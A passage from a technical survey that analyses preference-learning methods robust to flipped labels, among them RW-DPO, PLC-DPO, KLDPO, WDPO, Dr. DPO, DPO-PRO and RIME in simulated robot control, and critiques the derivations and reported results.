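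Two settings control the method: the saturation weight and a cut c, which says how strongly the model must contradict a label before the method acts. Like PLC-DPO, RW-DPO divides each margin by an estimate of the margins' spread, but it does not subtract the mean. Every pair with a positive margin therefore keeps a weight of 1. For a negative standardized margin z, the new weight is

[k/(1 + k)] / (1 − e^(−|z|)), but never more than 1

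where k = (e^c − 1) × (1 − log w / log w_sat), w is the current weight and w_sat is the saturation weight. Once w is at or below w_sat, k is 0 and so is the new weight.

All weights start at 1, so with a cut of 0.85, k/(1 + k) is 1 − e^(−0.85), or 0.573. For a standardized margin of −2, dividing this by 1 − e^(−2), or 0.865, gives a weight of 0.66 after the first update. The table shows how later updates depend on the saturation weight if the margin stays at −2.

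| Update | Weight if w_sat = 0.005 | Weight if w_sat = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0 |

With the lower saturation weight, no contradiction is strong enough to reverse a label, because the weight cannot fall below 0.54 at this cut. But even a weight of 0.64 reduces the pair's gradient weight by 73% when the raw margin is near zero.

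Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can recover the direction of the true preference in a linear model even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. They assume that reward gaps grow with the dataset, because one label is not enough to detect a flip on a close pair. They also assume that the initial DPO model points in nearly the right direction. Flips that depend on the pair can break this assumption even when most labels are correct. Suppose the true preference depends only on accuracy, but flips occur exactly where a mixture of accuracy and style would favour the other response. The recorded labels then fit the mixture, so DPO learns it and RW-DPO stays close to it.

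### Simulations with known preferences

RW-DPO barely beat the constant-rate mixture in the earlier simulation with feature-dependent flips. Luo and colleagues also simulated random flips and data without flips. They used 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with 10 or 50 features, and repeated each setting 100 times. The angle in the table measures only the error in the direction of the learned weights. The results with flips are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

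| Method | Relative error, no flips | Relative error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips | Angle, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.632 | 0.666 | 33.9° |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.556 | 33.9° |
| Constant-rate mixture | 0.311 | 0.385 | 0.530 | 32.7° |
| PLC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.536 | 33.1° |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.381 | 0.526 | 32.4° |

Under feature-dependent flips, RW-DPO leads the constant-rate mixture by 0.004. This lead is statistically reliable, at about six standard errors, but too small to matter much in practice, and it disappears at some flip rates. At 10%, the mixture's error was 0.264 and RW-DPO's was 0.266. At 40%, rDPO had the lowest error, 0.841 against 0.852 for RW-DPO, although every method's direction was off by more than 55° at that rate.

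More extensive tuning may explain part of RW-DPO's lead. The researchers chose among 18 combinations of settings for RW-DPO and three to seven for the other methods, using clean validation labels that a developer would rarely have. When they fixed the saturation weight at 0.005 and tuned only the cut, RW-DPO's error rose to 0.531 with feature-dependent flips and 0.393 with random flips. The constant-rate mixture did slightly better in both cases.

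RW-DPO has a clearer advantage when no labels are flipped, because it leaves most weights at 1. The mixture's error is 0.311 because it has to assume some flips.

The simulations also include a case that suits reversal, in which the researchers flipped 5% or 10% of all labels, choosing only pairs with a reward gap of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips by giving them a weight below 1, and flagged only 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO found 99% of the flips but also marked 15% of the correct labels as flipped. A simple method that discards the least likely labels was about as selective as RW-DPO, discarding 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the correct labels. The constant-rate mixture, which flags nothing, learned the direction almost exactly as well as RW-DPO, and both had an angle error of 5.3°.

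Reversals were rarer than flags. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, RW-DPO reversed 56% of these flips, and 99% of the labels it reversed were flips. It reversed 85% of flips when they occurred only at gaps of at least 4.5, and 27% when the minimum gap was 1.5. Reversal can therefore be very accurate if the model is correctly specified and the flips are on easy pairs.

### Language models trained on flipped labels

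Luo and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with randomly flipped labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used Skywork to compare each model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. The win rates are averages over three training runs, measured after two passes through the data.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Mean |
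|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% |

The gains over DPO are large. After the second pass, extra flips did not visibly lower the win rate of PLC-DPO or RW-DPO. After one pass, however, increasing the flips from 10% to 30% lowered RW-DPO's win rate from 46.2% to 31.6% and PLC-DPO's from 44.8% to 32.6%.

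Because the flips were uniform, the test does not show that either method has an advantage under instance-dependent noise. It also does not evaluate RW-DPO's reversals, because with a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005, RW-DPO could only reduce a label's influence. The comparison also omits the constant-rate mixture.

PLC-DPO's tests include RE-PO, which is close to that missing control. Cho and colleagues trained the same kind of Qwen model for one pass with some labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates on the Vicuna benchmark against a DPO model trained without added flips.

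| Injected flips | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 55.0% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| 30% | 38.8% | 56.9% | 61.9% |

Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about five points, and each comes from a single training run. PLC-DPO's lead over RE-PO is too large for sampling error to explain, but its lead over ROPO is less certain. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two other datasets and averaged the scores on three benchmarks. With 20% of labels flipped, ROPO matched PLC-DPO on one dataset and beat it by 1.5 points on the other. With 30% flipped, PLC-DPO led by 3.0 and 0.8 points. ROPO cannot reverse a label, so these results give little reason to think reversal is necessary.

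RE-PO's weak results may come more from the scale of the margins than from its assumption about flips. The shared training settings used a β of 0.01, which keeps DPO margins close to zero. At a margin of −0.2 and a reliability of 0.9, RE-PO's probability that the label is correct is 0.88, barely below the initial 0.9. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO avoid this problem by standardizing the margins. A fair control would be RE-PO with standardized margins or with a β tuned for it.

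PLC-DPO's experiments also include a baseline called rDPO. This baseline may not be the flip correction that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, because the paper cites a 2024 study of response length as the source of rDPO.

### Where the corrections fell

Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check whether each method's corrections fell on the flipped pairs. They measured correction in RW-DPO by how far each weight fell below 1, and in PLC-DPO by how much weight the loss gave to the reversed label. If a method spread its corrections at random, the share on flipped pairs would equal the flip rate.

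| Injected flips | PLC-DPO: share of correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO: share of correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO: share of flagged labels that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 50% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, whereas RW-DPO's did so at 1.7 to 2.6 times the chance rate. But RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs. At most half of its flags were correct, so reversing every flagged label would not have reduced the number of errors at any flip rate.

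Cho and colleagues found better targeting in their own data. With 20% of labels flipped at random, PLC-DPO's average flipped share was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. The difference between the studies may be due to when the shares were calculated. Cho and colleagues accumulated them over training, while Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the final model, which had seen every label twice and may have fitted many of the flips.

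But another diagnostic in *PLC-DPO* suggests the opposite. When the researchers corrupted what they describe as hard pairs, the average flipped share at a 5% flip rate was 0.07 on the corrupted pairs and 0.28 on the rest. The two groups were nearly equal at 20%, and the share was clearly higher on corrupted pairs only at 30%, at 0.55 against 0.43. PLC-DPO therefore did badly at low flip rates. *PLC-DPO* does not explain how the hard pairs were selected, but if the flips really were concentrated on them, this test would be more relevant to instance-dependent noise than one with uniform flips.

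The win rates are therefore poor evidence that these methods repair labels. PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO even though its corrections appeared to be random. Both also beat DPO trained on the original labels, so undoing the injected flips cannot by itself explain their win rates. Their accuracy suggests that they did not correct natural noise in the original labels either. After training with 30% flips, accuracy on held-out pairs with no added flips was 61.0% for PLC-DPO and 61.2% for RW-DPO, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO.

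A method that repaired labels should order new pairs more accurately, not less. The gain in generated text may instead come from how the corrections limit or redirect training as a whole. Giving RW-DPO's weights to randomly chosen pairs would test this. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain would not come from finding flipped labels.

### Injected ties

PLC-DPO's tied state addresses pairs for which neither label is correct. To test it, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses and chose the winner of each at random. They compared each method with DPO trained on the same data, averaging results over three benchmarks.

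| Injected ties | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew as ties became more common, but the tied state may not be the reason. The researchers used a PLC-DPO model trained without injected ties to score the dataset with 30% ties. The average tied share was 0.094 on injected ties and 0.084 on other pairs, while the flipped share differed more, at 0.194 and 0.127. PLC-DPO therefore treated many ties as possible flips, which also weakens their influence.

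An ablation without injected noise suggests the same. Removing the flipped state lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6%. The researchers chose the four evaluation sets in that average because those sets showed the clearest trend, so these differences may be larger than usual.

The tied share rises slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when a tie was their most common answer. With over 10,000 pairs, these differences are statistically clear, but they are too small to identify individual ties reliably.

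## Distributionally robust training against the worst reweighting of pairs

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to do well on every dataset within a fixed distance of the training data. Several researchers have applied it to DPO, and some present the result as protection against wrong labels. But standard DRO gives extra weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's predictions, whereas R3M, ROPO and Hölder-DPO reduce the influence of those pairs.

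### Why the worst case favours high losses

If P is the distribution of the training data, DRO looks for the model that minimizes

max over Q within distance ρ of P: average loss under Q

The allowed distributions Q form the uncertainty set, and ρ is its radius. One can imagine an adversary choosing the Q in this set that maximizes the current model's expected loss.

Suppose the adversary can only reweight the n training pairs, whose losses are L₁ to Lₙ. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ), cannot exceed ρ. To maximize Σ wᵢLᵢ under these two constraints, introduce a multiplier τ for the radius and μ for the sum, and set the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero:

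Lᵢ − τ[log(n wᵢ) + 1] − μ = 0

Only the loss Lᵢ and the weight wᵢ vary across pairs, so wᵢ is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). A small radius corresponds to a large τ and nearly equal weights. As τ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the pair with the highest loss.

The table shows this for four pairs with τ = 1. The model orders all four correctly, but one label is flipped. The last two columns show each weight multiplied by DPO's gradient weight, 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the label.

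| Label | Model margin | Loss | Worst-case weight | Share of DPO's gradient | Share of worst-case gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.13 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Correct | 1 | 0.31 | 11% | 16% | 4% |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.47 | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Flipped | −2 | 2.13 | 67% | 53% | 87% |

The flipped pair's weight rises from 25% to 67%, and the average loss doubles from 0.76 to 1.53. The new weights are at a distance of about 0.40 from equal weights.

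*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that the worst-case distribution in distributionally robust optimization (DRO) magnifies the influence of outliers, whereas resisting corruption requires reducing it. *DORO* (2021) identifies sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause of DRO's poor and unstable performance, and proposes an outlier-robust version. In an experiment in *Contextures* (2025), DRO's results fluctuated during training although its training loss was fairly stable, so the optimizer was not the cause.

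The argument for DRO is that it helps the model learn from examples that are hard but correctly labelled. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) argues that ordinary training often neglects rare and difficult examples in favour of common, easy ones. In the earlier example of medical emergencies, correctly labelled pairs have a margin of −4 under the model. With τ = 1, DRO gives such a pair about 55 times the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 0, compared with about twice in DPO. The extra weight helps if the label records a rare preference and does great harm if the label has been flipped, but DRO weights both cases equally because their loss is the same.

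### Dr. DPO uses the best case

Dr. DPO has DRO in its full name, "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", but its formula reduces the weight of high-loss pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaced the average DPO loss with

−β′ log mean[exp(−L/β′)]

where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. Differentiating this gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−L/β′), which is the worst-case formula with the sign reversed. At the default β′ of 1, the weight is proportional to p. The flipped pair in the example then gets 5% of the weight and 16% of the gradient.

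The sign changes because Wu and colleagues choose the distribution that maximizes the log-likelihood of the labels. Log-likelihood is the negative of the loss, so this choice minimizes the weighted loss. Their example has two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second pair's label is flipped. At β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, and the weighted total improves from −1.1 to −0.2. They call this a worst-case distribution, but the worst case would reverse the weights and give a total of −2.0.

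The same sign affects the guarantee. In the Dr. DPO theorem, the Dr. DPO loss plus a term for sampling error is given as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution without flips. But the proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below.

Dr. DPO therefore belongs with the methods that down-weight contradicted pairs. At β′ = 1, minimizing its loss over the whole dataset is the same as maximizing the average p. The quantity 1 − p has the same constant-sum property as part of ROPO's loss, so flipping labels uniformly at a rate below one half does not change the best model. This holds only approximately in practice because training computes the average over batches. Like Hölder-DPO, Dr. DPO is redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues do not classify it that way.

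### Shifts in preferences

The two methods that actually train against the worst case are meant to address distribution shift rather than preference noise. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, want a model to serve users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. *TPO* (2026) also classifies these methods under distribution shift, and places Dr. DPO and rDPO under preference noise.

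Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO) uses the uncertainty set derived above. At each step it computes weights proportional to exp(L/τ) and minimizes the weighted loss. The developer chooses τ directly instead of setting the radius.

Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) measures distance by how far the data have to move, so the adversary can alter the pairs themselves. The exact problem is too hard to solve for a large model, so Xu, Vemuri and colleagues use an approximation:

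average DPO loss + ρ × √(mean of ‖∇L‖²)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pair, not the model's parameters. The penalty discourages models whose loss changes sharply when the data change slightly. For each pair, this gradient equals 1 − p times the margin's sensitivity to the text, so contradicted labels tend to contribute most here too. Training can reduce their contribution by making the model less sensitive to the text or by fitting it to those labels.

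For models with fixed features and a trainable final layer, the researchers prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4) for both robust methods, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs for the robust methods and 4 times as many for DPO. The researchers attribute the slower rate to difficulties in the proof and leave improving it as an open question. Error here means distance from the parameters that do best against the adversary, rather than those that match the annotators' true preferences. The theory also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not guarantee recovery from flipped labels. The result behind WDPO's approximation also requires a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

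Their experiments changed the preferences at test time and did not flip any labels. In one, they trained GPT-2 on preferences based mostly on how strongly a text expressed fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best when the test preferences closely matched the training preferences and got worse as the two diverged, while both robust methods stayed stable.

In another experiment, they trained Llama models on pairs of responses. To make each pair, they scored ten responses with a reward model and took the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table gives scores on four benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), multistep reasoning (MuSR) and general knowledge (MMLU). The KLDPO models use τ = 0.005.

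| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MuSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains on two benchmarks are large, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost 10 points on MuSR. The published comparison omits the models' scores before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved the models or only damaged them less than DPO did. The experiment paired the best of ten responses with the worst, which produces unusually clear labels, so it did not test the conditions in which extra weight on high-loss pairs would be most harmful.

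Other versions change what the adversary may do. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation distance to protect against shifts in prompts. *TPO* sets separate limits on changes in groups, prompts and preferences.

### DPO-PRO and uncertain label probabilities

DPO-PRO lets the adversary change only the labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that an adversary that can reweight whole pairs may concentrate on very unlikely prompts, which makes training too cautious. They also argue that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about what people prefer.

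Their method needs a soft score q for each pair, an estimate of the probability that annotators prefer y₁. This can come from several human votes, repeated queries to a judge model or a reward model. The adversary may replace q with any probability q̃ that satisfies

(q̃ − q)² / [q(1 − q)] ≤ ρ

The worst choice moves q by √(ρq(1 − q)), stopping at 0 or 1, in whichever direction contradicts the model's current preference. If m is the model's margin for y₁, the loss becomes

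−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m) + √(ρq(1 − q)) × |m|

whenever the probability does not hit 0 or 1. This needs no approximation and costs almost nothing to compute. By construction, it is at least as large as the expected DPO loss under any label probability in the set.

The extra term penalizes large margins, most strongly when q is near one half. If q is within ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)) of one half, minimizing the loss gives a margin of exactly zero, which removes the preference. At ρ = 0.1, this range runs from 35% to 65%, so even a pair with a real 60% preference gets a margin of zero.

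The penalty is zero when q = 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO when each pair has a single yes-or-no label, as in HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest smoothing such labels first, but this gives every pair the same uncertainty.

### A limit on total error does not locate the errors

A radius limits how far the data may be from the distribution that matters, but it does not indicate which pairs are wrong. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the kind of shift the method protects against depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its radius.

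Suppose 20% of a dataset's labels are flips. Removing them and spreading their weight over the other pairs takes a Kullback–Leibler distance of log(1/0.8), or 0.223. A developer who wants the set to include the corrected dataset therefore needs a radius of at least 0.223. But raising the flips' share of the weight from 20% to 50% takes exactly the same distance:

0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) = 0.223

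If the model has learned the correct preferences, the adversary will choose the second dataset. Half its labels are wrong, so for a model that gives every pair the same margin, the best margin is zero. The robust loss bounds the loss on the corrected data, but training on it may prevent the model from learning anything.

The next table shows the preferences each method learns with unlimited labels, if it can fit every pair separately. KLDPO multiplies each gap in the recorded labels by τ/(1 + τ), if each update treats the weights as constants. Dr. DPO multiplies the gap by β′/(β′ − 1) when β′ is above 1, and otherwise raises it without limit. In the second case, as before, 77% of recorded labels favour the better response.

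| Method | True 60%, no flips | True 95%, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 77% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 55% | 65% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 50% | 64% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 69% | 92% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | 100% |

KLDPO and DPO-PRO weaken the preference in both cases, which makes sense if the developer fears that future users will disagree with the annotators. But when flips have already weakened the recorded preference, weakening it again moves the estimate further from the truth, as cDPO does. Dr. DPO moves the estimate in the right direction but also exaggerates the genuine near-tie.

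### Tests with added noise

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after reversing randomly chosen labels. The table gives preference accuracy, except in the last column, which gives the win rate over the dataset's preferred responses, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 49.0% |
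| rDPO | 62.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO led at every flip rate and drifted no further from the reference model than DPO did. However, the win rate is hard to interpret, because Dr. DPO's was five points higher with 40% flips than on the unmodified data. Its lead over DPO also fell from 12.7 to 8.2 points in a second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7. When the researchers masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens to test the effect of ambiguity, Dr. DPO's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than DPO's. The flips were uniform, as in most tests of these methods.

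Kim, Verma and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by training a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback with soft scores from a reward model. They added noise by replacing each score q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q), its expected value under a uniform flip rate α. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Method | No added noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
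| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO led only at α = 0.6, where the noise reverses the preferred response in every pair and all the noisy scores lie between 40% and 60%. At ρ = 0.1, the best margin for scores in this range is zero, so the DPO-PRO loss is lowest for the reference model. DPO-PRO's lead is therefore what one would expect from a method that learns very little from reversed labels. The reference model's win rate would show whether DPO-PRO learned anything useful, but the comparison does not include it.

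### The public-health task

A second test of DPO-PRO uses data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends health information to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week. Given an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries", the language model writes a formula that assigns a value to each mother's engagement with the programme. A simulation then uses the formula to allocate the calls.

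For each pair of formulas, GPT-4o mini compared the simulated results ten times, and the share of votes became the soft score. The dataset had 9,500 pairs for 190 instructions. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4o mini compare the resulting call allocations with those from the formulas in the dataset.

| Method | No added noise | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0% | 54.8% |
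| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 35.3% | 63.9% |

Plain DPO beats DPO-PRO by almost 20 points without added noise but trails it by almost 19 with noise. The researchers take this as evidence of robustness, but a robust method should lose less when noise increases, whereas DPO-PRO gained 28.6 points. With α = 0.3, its loss is lowest at a margin of zero unless at least nine of the ten votes agreed, and the target is only about 55% even when all ten did. The noisy labels should therefore have changed the model very little. Perhaps training on the original labels harmed the model, or results vary widely between runs.

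A later version of the study, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), did not reproduce DPO's lead. It repeated the task with Phi-3 Mini and also measured the reward each allocation earned under human-designed formulas.

| Method | Reward, no added noise | Reward, α = 0.3 | Win rate, no added noise | Win rate, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
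| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

DPO-PRO earned higher reward than DPO in both conditions, but the win rates were mixed. Adding noise raised the reward for every method, including plain DPO. The researchers suggest that the original labels were already very noisy and that the extra noise kept the models from overfitting them. If so, the first column does not measure how much robust training reduces performance on clean data.

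### The cost of robustness and the choice of radius

UltraFeedback gives a better estimate of that loss in performance. Without added noise, DPO-PRO's win rate was 0.5 points below DPO's at the smallest radius and 3.4 points below at the largest. When a reward model was the judge instead, DPO-PRO did better than DPO at the two smaller radii, so whether DPO-PRO is better or worse than DPO can depend on the measure.

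The right radius cannot be inferred from the labels. In the UltraFeedback test, smaller radii generally did better without added noise and larger ones lost less performance as noise increased, but the public-health task showed no consistent pattern. For Dr. DPO, the best β′ fell as flips became more common, so choosing it also requires some knowledge of the flip rate. Held-out data may not be enough to make these choices either. *DORO* tested model-selection rules, including choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss, and found none satisfactory.

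KLDPO's τ is especially hard to interpret, because a fixed value corresponds to a radius that changes during training. Every pair starts with the same loss, and so the same weight whatever τ is, but the weights can become extreme as the losses spread out. The published experiments use τ from 0.005 to 0.1. At 0.005, if one pair's loss is 0.05 higher than another's, it gets about 22,000 times the other's weight, so a single flipped label could dominate an update.

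## A test in simulated robot control: feature-dependent teacher errors

Researchers can use simulated robots to test label corrections against a known reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour, and a reward model learns from those choices. The robot then trains to score highly under the reward model while the teacher labels new clips.

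A January 2026 study used this setting to test whether a correction designed for random flips can handle errors that depend on the behaviour in the clips. The correction still helped in most cases, but some kinds of error greatly reduced its advantage, and on one task it often did harm.

### Simulated teachers

According to *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, research in this field relies mainly on synthetic labellers because human labels take effort to collect. The benchmark *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines six teachers that judge clips by total true reward. The clips are 50 steps long in the DeepMind Control Suite, where robots learn to walk or run, and 25 in Meta-world, where robot arms handle objects.

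- Oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total.
- Stoc chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- Mistake reverses Oracle's label with probability 0.1.
- Skip declines to compare two clips that both earn little.
- Equal calls close pairs a tie.
- Myopic multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by 0.9^(H−t), so later steps count more.

In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of Myopic's total weight. Myopic therefore tends to overrate clips that start badly and end well, so its errors depend on the pair.

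Lee and colleagues tested two methods without explicit denoising. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Label smoothing, which cDPO also uses, improved results only slightly on a walking task with the Mistake teacher.

### How RIME filters labels

One of those two methods, PEBBLE, has the robot explore before any labels arrive and later rescores the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added a filter for wrong labels to PEBBLE. It also trained the reward model during exploration so that the filter would not start from random predictions.

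The filter uses the loss −log p, where p is the reward model's probability for the recorded label. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, every flipped label must have a loss of at least

−log(1 − e^(−ρ))

At ρ = 0.2, correct labels have losses up to 0.2 and flipped ones have losses of at least 1.71, so a cut between these values separates them perfectly. RIME approximates the bound and adds some tolerance:

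cut = −log ρ + ρ/2 + b × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and b falls from 3 to 1 during training. RIME keeps labels with losses below the cut, reverses those with losses above 6.9 (a probability below 0.001 under the model), and leaves out the rest.

With 30% uniform flips and 1,000 labels, RIME earned an average return of 741 on the Walker task, compared with 431 for PEBBLE. With the Myopic teacher, RIME earned 952 to PEBBLE's 763 on Walker, and 688 to PEBBLE's 623 on Quadruped, a task with a four-legged robot. RIME could therefore handle at least one kind of systematic error.

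Cheng and colleagues also had five students without robotics training teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with an expert-written reward function, but RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of the disagreements may reflect different ideas of a good backflip rather than mistakes.

### Teachers whose errors follow a rule

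The 2026 study replaced random flips with rules based on the two clips, A and B. For each rule, the researchers set a threshold t so that the teacher mislabelled 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs. The teacher reverses the correct label under these conditions:

- **Trajectory-feature noise:** f(A, B) > t, where f measures the size of a chosen feature, such as the torque in the robot's joints or how far a robot arm moves.
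- **Trajectory-similarity noise:** ‖A − B‖ < t, so the teacher confuses similar movements. Another version uses ‖z(A) − z(B)‖ < t, where z is a neural network's compressed description of a clip.
- **Margin-dependent noise:** |m| < t, where m is the difference between the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the clips.
- **Adversarial noise:** −log q < t, where q is the reward model's probability for the wrong label. This rule deliberately chooses flips with low losses, which RIME is likely to trust.

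Hybrid noise combines the margin score with a feature or similarity score. Language-model noise comes from a vision-language model that compares images of the robot. Its label is wrong when it disagrees with the ranking under the true reward, so the researchers do not set the error rate.

The rule-based teachers are a harsher test than most human annotators would be. As in the main test of FA-DPO, each pair's flip probability is either 0 or 1. The margin-dependent teacher is always wrong when the model predicts a near-tie, whereas a person choosing at random between two equally good clips would be wrong half the time. A human annotator also could not see the model's predictions and make mistakes on exactly those pairs.

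### Where denoising helped and where it hurt

The researchers compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods without explicit denoising, SURF and RUNE. SURF adds labels predicted by the reward model to the training data, and RUNE uses the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration. The researchers ran each setting five times.

The table gives the average returns of RIME and PEBBLE, in that order, when 30% of the labels are wrong. Cheetah is a running task, and Button Press is a Meta-world task with a different reward scale. The last column shows how often, across six tasks and four noise levels, RIME had the higher average.

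| Noise type | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | RIME ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 | 2,782 / 259 | 20 of 24 |
| Trajectory feature | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 | 3,477 / 290 | 23 of 24 |
| Trajectory similarity, direct distance | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 | 1,306 / 744 | 18 of 24 |
| Margin-dependent | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 | 865 / 518 | 16 of 24 |
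| Direct distance and margin | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 | 1,124 / 513 | 14 of 24 |

Denoising hurt performance most on Cheetah. With margin-dependent noise, PEBBLE beat RIME at all four noise levels, and at 40% noise, RIME's return was 2 and PEBBLE's was 188. With hybrid noise based on direct distance and margin, RIME's return at 40% was practically zero, while PEBBLE's was 280.

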